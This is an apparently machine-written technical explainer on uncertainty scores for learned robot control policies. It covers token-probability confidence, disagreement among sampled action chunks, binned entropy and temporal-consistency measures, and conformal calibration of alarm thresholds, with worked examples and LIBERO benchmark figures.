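# Uncertainty scores for robot control policies: confidence, disagreement across sampled actions, and conformal calibration

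## Robot policies that sample actions, and how an alarm threshold is set

An uncertainty score is a number that software computes before each of a robot's actions, and it should be high when the action is likely to go wrong. When the score passes a threshold, the robot stops or calls for a person. These scores are needed because many robots now run on controllers learned from recorded demonstrations, which can act wrongly with no outward sign of trouble. Researchers have to determine what a given score measures and where to set the threshold.

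When a robot arm has to pick up a ketchup bottle and put it in a basket, its controller might propose eight ways to grasp the bottle. A separate program ranks them, and the arm executes the top-ranked one, even if all eight would press too hard on the bottle. In *BOKBO* (short for "best of K bad options"), Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) describe this as a gap in the usual method, which has no step for rejecting every proposal.

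Sampling more proposals does not reliably produce a safe one. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, used a simulator that could play each proposal forward in an exact copy of the scene before the robot moved. When the controller's first proposal was unsafe, none of 64 proposals was safe 43% of the time on one set of tasks and 44% on another. Such cases are uncommon. In the main experiments with the same controller, the safety system departed from the first proposal at fewer than 5% of decisions. But one attempt at a task contains many decisions, and one bad grasp can make it fail. When no proposal is safe, the remaining option is to abstain, meaning not to execute the action, and the robot needs a signal to determine when to do so.

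### How a policy produces its actions

A policy is a trained model that maps a robot's observations to actions. Most of the policies discussed here are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on a pretrained vision-language model and take camera images and a written instruction as input. They usually output a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, rather than one action at a time. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which the policy outputs a chunk of H future actions, the robot executes the first h of them, and the policy then outputs a new chunk from a fresh observation. In Bolla's experiments, a chunk held ten actions, or half a second of motion, and the robot executed five before the next decision. A rollout is a complete attempt at a task, from the starting position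 to success or time-out.

Candidate sampling means drawing K chunks for the same observation (K = 8 in the opening example) and executing the one that a scorer ranks highest. Why the chunks differ depends on how the policy generates them, and this matters a great deal for any score based on those differences.

Some policies generate actions much as a language model generates text. Designers convert the robot's motions into a fixed vocabulary of discrete tokens. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the observation and the tokens already chosen, and software draws one. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole action chunk without running the network again. A setting called the sampling temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities before each draw, and a higher temperature gives more varied chunks.

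Diffusion and flow matching instead produce the whole chunk together. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field has largely converged on flow matching. If a chunk holds ten actions of seven numbers each, the software first draws 70 random numbers from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The network takes these numbers and the observation as input and outputs a velocity, which gives the direction and speed in which to shift each of the 70. The software shifts the numbers a small step, runs the network again to get a new velocity, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps, until the 70 numbers form a smooth, usable motion. Diffusion models also start from noise and refine it in steps. In ordinary flow matching only the initial draw is random, so for a given observation the starting noise determines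 the chunk, and drawing new noise gives a different one.

This procedure doesn't produce a probability for the finished chunk. The probability could in principle be computed by tracking how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space of possible chunks along the way, but Römer, Seeliger and their co-authors judge that this takes too much computation to be practical for outputs with many dimensions. A score based on the policy's own probability therefore suits token-based policies better than flow-based ones, which now dominate.

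Researchers can also create candidates by adding random numbers, called action noise, to a single chunk. The noise doesn't come from the policy, and the researcher chooses its standard deviation, sigma, in advance. Singh and colleagues generate most of their candidates this way.

### What the spread among samples can mean

Chunks sampled for one observation may differ widely simply because there is more than one good way to act. If the demonstrators gripped bottles sometimes from the left and sometimes from the right, a well-trained policy will sample both grasps, and more data would not and should not change that. This spread is aleatoric uncertainty. But the policy may also be facing a bottle whose shape never occurred in training, so the demonstrations don't show what to do. This is epistemic uncertainty, and demonstrations with the new bottle would reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is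 the more obvious reason to call for help, since a robot with two good grasps only has to pick one.

To separate the two, statisticians consider all the models that the training data leave plausible and not just the one that training happened to produce. In practice, researchers approximate this set by training several copies of a network. Write A for one coordinate of the action and θ for the choice of model. The law of total variance then states that

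Var(A) = E[Var(A | θ)] + Var(E[A | θ]).

The total spread equals the average spread within each plausible model (the aleatoric part) plus the spread between the models' average outputs (the epistemic part).

For example, let A be the point where the gripper closes, in centimetres to the left (negative) or right (positive) of the bottle's centre. In a familiar scene, every plausible model samples −2 and +2 with equal probability. Each model has variance 4 and mean 0, so the total variance is 4 + 0. In an unfamiliar scene, half of the plausible models always output −2 and the other half always output +2. Each model has variance 0, but the variance of their means is 4, so the total is 0 + 4. The total is the same in both scenes, even though it comes from variation within each model in the first and disagreement between models in the second. Worse, a team with only one trained policy, as is usual,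 would sample it repeatedly and measure a variance of about 4 in the familiar scene and exactly 0 in the unfamiliar one.

Variance has a weakness too, because its between-model, or epistemic, term compares only averages. If one model samples −2 and +2 equally often while another always outputs 0, their averages agree and this term is zero, even though the models disagree. Römer, Seeliger and their co-authors use an analogous identity that replaces variance with entropy, a measure of how spread out a whole distribution is. The entropy of the pooled distribution equals the average entropy within the models plus a remainder, which measures how far the models' distributions depart, on average, from the pool. This remainder would detect the disagreement in the example.

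Neither identity includes action noise. Adding it to an action increases the spread by sigma squared in every coordinate, regardless of the scene or the training data.

### Task failure, safety violation and the LIBERO benchmarks

A rollout can go wrong through a task failure, meaning the robot does not complete the task, or a safety violation, meaning an event that someone has defined as harmful, such as excessive contact force. A safety violation can occur even when the robot completes the task.

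Much of the evidence on both comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) provides 130 tasks with written instructions and 50 human demonstrations of each, recorded by remote control. Three groups of ten tasks vary the positions of objects (LIBERO-Spatial), the objects themselves (LIBERO-Object) and the goals (LIBERO-Goal). The remaining hundred mix these, and the ten longest form LIBERO-Long, also called LIBERO-10. The original scoring counts a rollout as a success if the scene ends in the right state, for instance with the bottle in the basket, regardless of what happened on the way.

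Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, replayed the rollouts of 18 policies on LIBERO and checked them against physical limits. A rollout counted as unsafe if, among other things, a contact force exceeded 200 newtons, an object that the robot should not have touched moved more than 5 millimetres, or a carried object tilted more than 15 degrees. They dropped the tilt rule for tasks that require tilting, such as sliding a bottle into a wine rack. Fifteen of the policies succeeded in more than 90% of rollouts, yet each broke a limit in 18–28% of rollouts. GR00T-N1.7 completed its tasks 24.8 percentage points more often than the older OpenVLA-7B but was less safe, with 72.0% of rollouts free of violations compared with 77.4%.

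The violation rate depends heavily on how the force limit is set. Singh and colleagues set a separate limit for each object by adding 10 newtons to the force that human demonstrators almost never exceeded, with a minimum limit of 50 newtons. The limit is 99 newtons for the ketchup bottle and 260 for a pack of butter. When they tried 50 newtons for every object, the demonstrators exceeded the limit in 92% of the butter demonstrations, and the policy's measured violation rate was 45% instead of 8.6%. Under the per-object limits, a 120-newton grip on the ketchup is a violation and a 230-newton contact with the butter is acceptable. Fan and colleagues would classify both the opposite way, if the two groups' force readings are comparable. A claim that a score "predicts violations" therefore needs to include the definition of a violation.

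Standard LIBERO is also an easy test, since its evaluation tasks are the training tasks with objects slightly moved. Two variants from October 2025 change more. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) alters the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. In some of these settings, success rates fell from above 90% to zero. One failure was the sort a runtime monitor is meant to catch. When the salad dressing was removed from the scene, the arm still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on air.

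*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,030 tasks that vary seven factors, including camera position, lighting and the arm's starting pose. The success rate of the policy OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% to 59.7% when the camera position changed and to 37.2% when the starting pose changed. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall on LIBERO-Plus, with π0.5, a 2025 policy, close behind, though changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of the scene still cause trouble.

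### From recorded scores to a threshold

An engineer who has an uncertainty score still needs to decide how high it must be to trigger an alarm. The usual tool is split conformal calibration, called "split" because it uses recorded cases that were kept out of training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) implement it in a few lines of code in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. The procedure needs a calibration set of n recorded cases and a nonconformity score, which is any number that increases as a case looks more unusual or untrustworthy.

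Suppose the engineer collects 19 successful rollouts and notes the highest value that the score reached in each. Sorted, they are:

0.11, 0.14, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.21, 0.23, 0.24, 0.26, 0.29, 0.31, 0.33, 0.36, 0.38, 0.42, 0.47, 0.55, 0.62, 0.90

The engineer then picks a tolerated error rate, alpha. An error here is a false alarm, meaning the robot stops during a rollout that would have succeeded. The engineer accepts a 10% rate, so alpha = 0.1. The threshold is the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − alpha)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. In this case the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th score in the list is 0.62, so the robot stops whenever its score exceeds 0.62.

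*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. If nothing distinguishes the next successful rollout from the 19 recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are ranked together. The chance that it lands at or below the 18th recorded score is therefore 18/20, or 90%, and ties can only raise that figure. The "+ 1" in the rule counts the new rollout. The argument doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve or that the policy is any good.

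A lower target false-alarm rate requires more rollouts. With alpha = 0.05, the rank is 19 and the threshold rises to 0.90, the highest score. With alpha = 0.04, the rank is 20, but there are only 19 scores. By the convention in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), the threshold is then infinite, so the alarm never sounds. To guarantee at most 1% false alarms, the engineer needs at least 99 rollouts.

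The condition that nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones is called exchangeability. It means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case together would leave their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this condition. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) stresses that exchangeability is a weaker requirement than independent draws from one distribution, and that the method relies on the weaker one.

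This assumption is still hard to satisfy for robots. Calibrating on standard LIBERO and then moving the camera, as in LIBERO-Plus, violates it, and so does retraining the policy while keeping the old threshold. Consecutive decisions within a rollout are far more alike than decisions in different rollouts, so 19 scores from one rollout cannot replace scores from 19 separate rollouts. The example above therefore took a single number from each rollout. Römer, Kobras and their co-authors also treat the rollout as the unit, but they let the threshold vary during it because their scores change considerably over time and are often lowest at the start.

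### Scores with and without a right answer

Conformal methods were developed for prediction problems in which every calibration case has a known right answer. For example, the same 19 numbers could be a camera system's errors, in centimetres, in estimating a bottle's true position. The threshold would again be 0.62, meaning that the next bottle stands within 0.62 centimetres of the estimate with at least 90% probability. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2025) uses calibration in this way when it compares a robot's predicted safety margins with its true distances from obstacles. A poor camera system makes larger errors and so has a higher threshold, which shows the user that its estimates are imprecise.

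A monitor on a running robot has no such answer to compare with. Several different grasps might all have been fine, and the monitor can't determine whether a grasp will exceed the force limit until the arm has made it. At the moment of decision, it has only the observation, the sampled chunks and perhaps their probabilities. The threshold of 0.62 therefore means only that ordinary successful rollouts seldom score higher.

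The false-alarm guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one, as Angelopoulos and Bates show with random noise. If random numbers replaced the robot's score and the threshold were calibrated on successful rollouts, the false alarm rate would still be at most 10%. But the alarm would also stop only about 10% of the rollouts heading for failure, because random numbers are unrelated to whether a rollout succeeds.

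An engineer can also calibrate the threshold so that the guarantee limits missed dangers instead of false alarms. Feldman and colleagues did this by having people watch a robot and halt it when it became unsafe, then setting the threshold from those unsafe moments. With this calibration, a useless score can be recognized by how often it triggers the alarm. A score generated at random, for example, has to trigger it about 90% of the time to catch 90% of the dangers.

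An engineer who calibrates on successful rollouts without checking them for violations also sets a threshold that treats some unsafe behaviour as normal, because a rollout can succeed and still be unsafe. The safest LIBERO policy that Fan and colleagues tested, VLA-Adapter, succeeded in 97.6% of its rollouts and broke a limit in 18.0%. Even if every failure was also unsafe, about 16% of the successes were unsafe.

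## How confidence and disagreement scores are computed

A confidence score uses the probability that a policy gives to its own action. A disagreement score uses the distances between several actions sampled for the same observation. Neither needs recordings of failures, so both are attractive for robots that should not be crashed to collect data. But both scores change with details of the formula and the sampling that have little to do with whether the robot is about to fail.

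### Confidence from token probabilities

A token-based policy writes an action as m tokens. Let p_i be the probability that it gave to the i-th token drawn. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection, takes four scores from research on false statements by language models and applies them to these probabilities:

- mean negative log-likelihood: −(1/m) Σ log p_i
- maximum negative log-likelihood: the largest value of −log p_i
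- mean token entropy: (1/m) Σ H_i
- maximum token entropy: the largest value of H_i

The entropy at position i is H_i = −Σ p_i(v) log p_i(v), where the sum runs over every token v the policy could have drawn there. Perplexity, another common score, is e raised to the mean negative log-likelihood (with natural logarithms), so it ranks actions in the same order as that mean.

The mean negative log-likelihood of an action's tokens can give the same score to serious doubt about one token and mild doubt about all of them. If six of seven tokens have probability 0.9 and the seventh, for the height of the gripper, has probability 0.1, the mean is 0.42 and the maximum is 2.30. If all seven have probability 0.66, the mean and the maximum are both 0.42. The maximum separates these cases, but it tends to grow with the length of the output. If every token had an independent 1% chance of being improbable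 for some harmless reason, about 7% of seven-token actions and about half of all 70-token chunks would contain at least one such token.

Likelihood depends on which token the software draws, whereas entropy depends on the whole distribution. Suppose a policy can steer left or right around an obstacle, and one token decides which, with probability 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right. The entropy is 0.33 for either draw. The negative log-likelihood is 0.11 if the draw is left and 2.30 if it is right, so a negative log-likelihood score can trigger an alarm on a good route because the policy seldom takes it.

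Neither formula includes the physical distance between tokens. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over four neighbouring tokens has an entropy of 1.39, even though all four might move the gripper by almost the same amount, while an even split between left and right has an entropy of only 0.69, even though the motions are opposite. All four scores also stay low if a policy puts a probability of 0.99 on each token of a wrong action.

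### SentryVLA and the distance from an expert's action

*An Uncertainty-Guided and Failure-Aware Vision-Language-Action Model Control Framework for Robotics* (Chen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Texas at Arlington, describes applying conformal prediction directly to a policy's action tokens. The abstract of *ReconVLA* (Chen, Lyu and Beksi, 2026) is nearly the same, and Beksi was the thesis's first adviser. The two are one project, so they aren't independent support for the idea. The current version of the 2026 paper calls the system SentryVLA and doesn't use token probabilities in its action score.

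SentryVLA samples ten action chunks from π0, a flow-matching policy, each from different starting noise. A small separate model estimates how far each chunk lies from what a human expert would have done. Its training target is d, the straight-line distance between the six motion numbers of the policy's action and those of the expert's action in the same recorded situation. The model outputs a value f that d should stay below 90% of the time. To calibrate f, SentryVLA applies the ranking rule for conformal thresholds to the differences d − f on held-out demonstrations, which gives a constant q. The score is U = f + q, and the robot executes the chunk with the lowest U.

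Because q is the same for every candidate, it can't change which one has the lowest score, so the selection depends only on the learned model. The conformal step only corrects how often the true distance stays below the score. In one test, it raised that share from 89.4% to 90.0%. Chen and colleagues note that the guarantee applies to a single candidate before selection. It doesn't cover the selected candidate or a whole rollout.

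On LIBERO-Object, executing the lowest-scoring candidate raised π0's success rate from 56% to 73%. Choosing one of the ten candidates at random gave 57%, and averaging all ten gave 66%, so more than half of the gain required no score. As a failure alarm on the same tasks, the score reached an AUROC of 0.884. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.) A measure of abrupt changes in the acceleration of the action sequence, which requires no training, also reached 0.884. On LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Goal, tested with separate rollouts, SentryVLA's action score had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.57.

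This may be partly because the target is distance from one expert's action, which penalises good routes that the expert did not take. By the same measure, expert actions from different demonstrations were 0.272 apart on average, while the policy's actions were only 0.158 from the expert's.

### What makes the samples differ

Suppose an arm has to carry a cup past an obstacle, and the demonstrators went past it on both sides. The software samples eight chunks. At one moment in the planned motion, the chunks place the gripper at these sideways positions, in centimetres from the obstacle's centre:

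−10.2, −10.1, −9.9, −9.8, 9.8, 9.9, 10.1, 10.2

Suppose four of eight sampled action chunks go left and four go right, with little variation within each group. An engineer needs to know what caused the differences before choosing a formula to measure the disagreement.

In a token-based policy, the sampled actions are drawn at random from the policy's own probabilities. Sampling at temperature T replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to sum to one. If the left route has a probability of 0.9 and the right route 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes these to 0.75 and 0.25. If the routes are 20 centimetres apart, the variance of the sideways position rises from 36 to 75 square centimetres, although the scene and the trained network are unchanged. An alarm threshold calibrated at one temperature is therefore wrong for another.

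In a flow-matching policy, sampled action chunks differ because they start from different noise. Designers normally keep the scale of this noise at its training value, and the network determines how far apart the resulting chunks are. Different starting points can lead to nearly the same chunk in one scene and to two separate groups of chunks in another. The usual diffusion sampler also adds fresh noise at its intermediate steps. With either sampler, the spread reflects something the policy has learned, but measuring it takes more computation because the policy must generate several chunks. Chen and colleagues measured 121 milliseconds for one π0 chunk on an A40 graphics card, 231 for ten and 360 for twenty.

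The third possibility is to add noise to the actions. The spread then reflects only the noise level σ that the researcher chose. Two noisy copies of an action chunk of d numbers have an expected squared distance of 2dσ².

Candidate-sampling systems differ in whether the spread of their candidates depends on the spread of the policy's own samples. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) first draws a small number of actions from the policy. It fits a Gaussian distribution to their movement and rotation values, decides the gripper command by majority vote, and draws a larger set of candidates from the fitted distribution. A separately trained vision-language model then scores the candidates and picks one. Because the Gaussian is fitted to the policy's samples, the candidates spread out more when those samples do. However, a Gaussian fits poorly if the samples form two groups. A Gaussian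 fitted to the eight positions above would be centred on the obstacle with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and 38% of the new candidates would fall within 5 centimetres of the obstacle's centre.

MG-Select, from *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision Language Action Models* (2025), samples candidate actions from the policy's token probabilities instead of adding Gaussian noise, and scores them with the policy itself. It also runs the policy with the instruction and the robot's state masked out, which gives a deliberately poorly informed reference. It then selects the candidate whose token probabilities differ most from that reference by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. This favors actions that depend strongly on the instruction and the state. An action can also depend strongly on a misread instruction, so a high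 score doesn't show that the action is correct.

All these samples come from a single set of trained weights. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore treats variation among samples from one fixed model as mainly aleatoric, and alters the model to get an epistemic signal.

### Pairwise distance and variance

The simplest disagreement score is the average straight-line (L2) distance over all pairs of samples. In the obstacle example, the eight samples make 28 pairs. The distance averages 20 centimetres across the 16 pairs that join a left sample to a right one, and is at most 0.4 centimetres in each of the other 12. The average over all 28 pairs is 11.5 centimetres.

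Variance per dimension is the average squared distance of the samples from their mean, calculated separately for each number in the action. In the example, the mean is 0, which is the middle of the obstacle, and the variance is 100.025 square centimetres. The gap between the two groups contributes 100 of this, and the spread within them contributes 0.025. *SAFE* uses the total variance across all dimensions. For K samples, the average squared pairwise distance is 2K/(K − 1) times this total, so using both adds no information. The total depends on the units, because it combines movement in centimetres, rotation in degrees and gripper commands, and whichever has the largest variance dominates.

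A related score multiplies spreads instead of adding them. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a version called EigenScore in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*. It is log det(Σ + εI), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the sampled actions and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Because the spreads are multiplied, close agreement in one direction can cancel a large disagreement in another. For example, the determinant is about 1 if the sideways variance is 100 and the height variance is 0.01, and it is also about 1 if both variances are 1.

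Some methods compute what they call "entropy" from the covariance of the sampled actions. One example is Adaptive Action Chunking (AAC), which decides how much of a chunk to execute. Covariance doesn't distinguish two tight groups of samples from one broad cloud, so this entropy, like the variance, is high in the obstacle example.

Comparing whole chunks step by step counts differences in timing as disagreement. Suppose one chunk moves the gripper through sideways positions 0, 0, 5, 10, 10 and another through 0, 5, 10, 10, 10. The total difference is 10, although both follow the same path and the second just starts earlier. Dynamic time warping removes this difference by letting a step in one chunk match several consecutive steps in the other. It keeps the steps in order and finds the matching with the lowest total distance, which here is zero. Ignoring timing is sensible when the arm is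 reaching for a bottle on a table, but it would hide a real disagreement if the bottle were on a moving conveyor belt.

### Action-chunk entropy

Römer, Kobras and colleagues designed action-chunk entropy (ACE), part of their failure predictor FIPER, for policies that have several good options. They argue that these options are usually discrete, such as passing left or right, and that before a success each sample should clearly belong to one of them. The score should therefore depend on how sharply defined the groups of samples are, not on the distance between them.

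The software first measures the range R of each coordinate in the calibration rollouts and sets the cell width to a fixed fraction of R. At each decision, it samples a batch of chunks. For each future step, it divides the region that the samples span into cells, finds the share p_c of samples in each cell c, and computes the entropy in bits, −Σ p_c log₂ p_c. ACE is the sum of these entropies over all the steps in the chunk. Treating the steps separately keeps the number of cells manageable, since a histogram over whole chunks would need far more samples than a graphics card can produce in time. Römer and colleagues use the gripper's predicted positions in space, even for policies that output joint velocities, because uncertainty about a joint may not matter to the task.

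If the calibration range in the obstacle example is 60 centimetres and the fraction is one tenth, each cell is 6 centimetres wide. The eight samples span 20.4 centimetres and need four cells. The first cell holds the four left samples and the last holds the four right ones, so the entropy is 1 bit. Eight scattered samples at −12, −9, −5, −2, 2, 5, 9 and 12, some of which run into the obstacle, fill four cells with two samples each, for an entropy of 2 bits. Their variance is only 63.5, so the scattered plan is rated safer by variance but riskier by binned entropy. The table adds three more cases with the same cell width.

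| Eight samples at one future step | Variance (cm²) | Binned entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Four left and four right, 20 cm apart | 100.0 | 1 |
| Scattered, some into the obstacle | 63.5 | 2 |
| Two each on four good routes, at −14, −5, 5 and 14 cm | 110.5 | 2 |
| Four left and four right of a thin post, 5 cm apart | 6.3 | 0 |
| All eight into the obstacle | 0.02 | 0 |

Binned entropy ignores the distance between options, but it still rises with their number. Four equally good routes get the same 2 bits as the scattered plan. In one task that Römer and colleagues used, a robot stacks three blocks in any of six valid arrangements. A policy that had learned all six equally well could reach 2.6 bits at a single step without being unsure how to complete the task. They acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that varied demonstrations can make ACE high even in successful calibration rollouts,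 which raises the threshold and lets more failures through.

The score also depends on cell width. Cells of 6 centimetres merge the routes around a thin post, while extremely narrow cells would separate all eight samples and give 3 bits, the maximum for eight samples. Each added dimension multiplies the number of cells, so the samples are spread more thinly. Römer and colleagues drew between 30 and 256 chunks per decision. Park and colleagues allowed each sampling method only ten, because large policies are slow, and left these methods out of their physical-robot tests.

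Treating the steps separately also ignores how they connect. If four chunks start on the left and cross to the right through the obstacle, and four do the reverse, each step except the crossing has four samples on each side, just as it would if no chunk crossed. Cluster entropy, which *SAFE* and Park and colleagues also tested, groups samples that lie within a set distance of one another, instead of using cells, and takes the entropy of the group sizes. It also gives 1 bit in the original obstacle example, and its distance setting plays the same role as ACE's cell width.

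### Comparing one decision with the next

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced STAC, short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency, to detect erratic behaviour, such as a robot that jitters between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. STAC uses the overlap between successive plans. For example, when a robot executes five of ten planned actions and then plans again, the last five actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first five of the new one.

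Comparing one old chunk with one new chunk would often give a false alarm, since two random draws can fall on different sides even if the policy hasn't changed its plan. STAC therefore samples a batch at each decision and compares the two distributions over the shared moments. One distance that Agia and colleagues suggest is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a similarity function k, which is near 1 for two nearly identical pieces of motion and near 0 for very different ones. For old samples a and new samples b,

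MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b).

If the old and new batches both split evenly between left and right, the three averages are all 0.5 and the distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. STAC therefore does not flag a stable choice between two routes, although variance would, and ACE would score it at 1 bit per step. If every old sample goes left and every new one goes right, which is the kind of erratic behaviour STAC was built to detect, the distance is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, the largest possible value.

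The difficult case is in between, when the robot has moved a little to the left. All the new samples may then sensibly go left, although half of the old ones went right, so the distance is 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5. The score jumps even though the policy has just settled on one direction, which is harmless. Römer and colleagues criticise STAC for this and report that it performed poorly in tasks with many valid options.

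Agia and colleagues note that STAC can't detect a policy that is consistently wrong, such as one that puts an object in the wrong place or stands still. They pair it with a vision-language model that checks the video for lack of progress. That model took 14 seconds on average to respond, so they use it only for failures that are not urgent.

The method also needs overlapping chunks of actions. OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so Park and colleagues instead compared the actions sampled at neighbouring time steps. This is a weaker test of consistency than the original because those actions are meant for different moments and can differ even when the robot is behaving correctly, such as when it slows down as it reaches a bottle.

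### Reading the spread from a single flow-matching sample

Sampling many chunks takes a lot of computation, and a flow-matching network already contains information about where nearby starting points would end up. In *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026) extract this information with a method called DUAC, which generates only one chunk.

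Let τ be the progress of the flow, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished chunk). Partway through, the unfinished chunk is still compatible with a range of finished ones. For the standard straight-line form of flow matching, the total variance of that range is

U(τ) = ((1 − τ)² / τ) × [d + (1 − τ) div v].

Here d is how many numbers the chunk contains, v is the velocity that the network outputs, and div v is its divergence, which measures whether neighbouring unfinished chunks are moving apart or together. When they move together, the divergence is negative and U is small. Computing the divergence exactly would take too long, so DUAC estimates it by probing the network in 40 random directions. Restricting the same calculation to one action in the chunk gives a score for that action.

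For the obstacle example, the formula gives a much lower value than variance does. Ben-Ami and colleagues use τ = 0.9, when it is almost certain which side an unfinished chunk will end up on. If one unit inside the flow stands for 10 centimetres, a perfectly trained network would give a score of about 0.025 square centimetres for the sideways position. This score reflects the spread within a group and leaves out the 100 square centimetres that the gap between the groups adds to the variance. At an earlier time, such as τ = 0.5, many unfinished chunks could still go to either side, so the score would include part of the gap's contribution.

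Ben-Ami and colleagues use the law of total covariance to write the full spread as the average spread around each unfinished chunk plus the variation between unfinished chunks. This resembles the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but here a single network produces both parts. The spread that remains after removing the gap between valid routes therefore doesn't measure missing training data.

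On average, the score rose steadily as they moved objects further from their usual positions in LIBERO-PRO and the success rate fell from 99.6% to 10.2%, but they didn't test the score as an alarm. They used it to decide how many actions to execute before planning again, by cutting the chunk where the average uncertainty rises most sharply. On LIBERO-PRO this gave a success rate of 49.2%, slightly above the 48.7% for AAC and 47.2% for always executing ten actions. Generating a chunk and its score took 204 milliseconds, compared with 583 for AAC's twenty samples and 68 for a chunk without a score.

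The clearest evidence that DUAC discounts harmless variety comes from a task where the robot puts two moka pots on a stove and can start with either one. Both methods succeeded in 75% of rollouts, but DUAC replanned 14.7% less often.

### Combining scores over a rollout

Each formula so far gives one number per decision or action. An alarm also needs a rule for combining these numbers during the rollout, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the formula.

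The simplest rule uses only the current value. It reacts at once, even to brief disturbances from which the policy would have recovered. When Römer and colleagues tried it with a threshold that varied over time, it flagged most of the successful rollouts. A sliding window instead adds up the last w values, which gives more weight to persistent problems but takes longer to respond. Suppose the score is normally 1 and the window covers five decisions. A single jump to 5 produces a higher current value than a lasting rise to 2, but the window sum is 9 for the jump and eventually reaches 10 for the lasting rise.

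A running total adds up every value since the start. Agia and colleagues chose this for STAC because it detects a robot that is slightly more erratic than usual throughout, which no single decision would reveal. But the total also grows when nothing is wrong. If successful rollouts last 20 decisions with a score of 1 each, their totals end at 20. A failed rollout with the same scores that runs until a 40-decision time limit passes 20 at the 21st decision. The alarm is correct, but it goes off only because the rollout has lasted longer than the successful ones. Römer and colleagues found that running totals detected failures late, and mostly because failed rollouts last longer.

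Their own window became a running total in two of their five tasks, because the best window for ACE was 45 decisions and rollouts in those tasks lasted at most 38 and 22 decisions. However, the threshold they used with it varied over time, so it compared each total with those of successful rollouts at the same stage. This removes much of the advantage of simply counting decisions.

Averaging over a whole rollout can hide short periods of uncertainty in a long task, according to *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026). For example, if token entropy is 0.1 for 95 decisions and 2.0 for the five in which the robot grasps a bottle, the average is 0.195. A rollout with an entropy of 0.2 at every decision would be rated more uncertain.

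## What the mathematical guarantees prove

Conformal calibration can turn any of these scores into an alarm with a guaranteed error rate. But the guarantee would hold even if the scores were random numbers, so it doesn't show that a score measures uncertainty.

Suppose a random-number alarm with alpha = 0.1 monitors 1,000 rollouts, of which 700 succeed and 300 fail. On average, it sounds in 70 of the successes and 30 of the failures. It catches 10% of failures and stays silent in 90% of successes, so its balanced accuracy (the average of those two rates) is 50%, no better than guessing. Of the rollouts with an alarm, 30% fail, the same as the overall failure rate, so the alarm doesn't help an operator predict which rollouts will fail.

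A score can perform even worse and still satisfy its guarantee. If a policy is most confident just before it fails, its uncertainty score is lowest in the rollouts that fail, so the alarm may miss every failure.

The guaranteed 10% is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out. An engineer has only one calibration set, and its threshold may be too low by chance. With 19 rollouts, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 20% if at most one of the 19 scores falls in the top fifth of the score distribution. The probability of this is 0.8¹⁹ + 19 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁸, or about 8%. With 199 rollouts, the probability that the rate exceeds 20% is below 0.1%.

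### False alarms over a whole rollout

Römer and colleagues calibrate FIPER only on successful rollouts. Their Proposition 1 states that a new successful rollout from the same distribution has a probability of at most alpha of triggering an alarm at any point during the rollout. They acknowledge that this covers only how well FIPER recognises successes. A bound on missed failures would need recordings of failures.

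An "at any time" guarantee is harder to prove because a rollout contains many decisions. Suppose the engineer pools 20 scores from each of 19 rollouts and sets the threshold so that 10% of the 380 scores exceed it. If the scores were independent, a new successful rollout of 20 decisions would have a 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% chance of at least one false alarm. If the scores within a rollout were always all high or all low, the chance would be 10%, and real rollouts fall between these two cases.

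The pooled scores aren't exchangeable either. They tend to be lower at the start of a rollout than later, so swapping the first score with the twelfth changes the joint probability. Calibration therefore needs a single score from each rollout.

The simplest choice is the highest score, as in the earlier example with 19 rollouts. If the highest score in a new rollout is below the threshold, all its scores are, so the bound covers the whole rollout no matter how its decisions depend on one another. But the threshold must exceed the normal peak. If the score is usually 1 while the arm moves and 5 while it grasps, the threshold is a little above 5, and a rise to 4 during the movement goes undetected.

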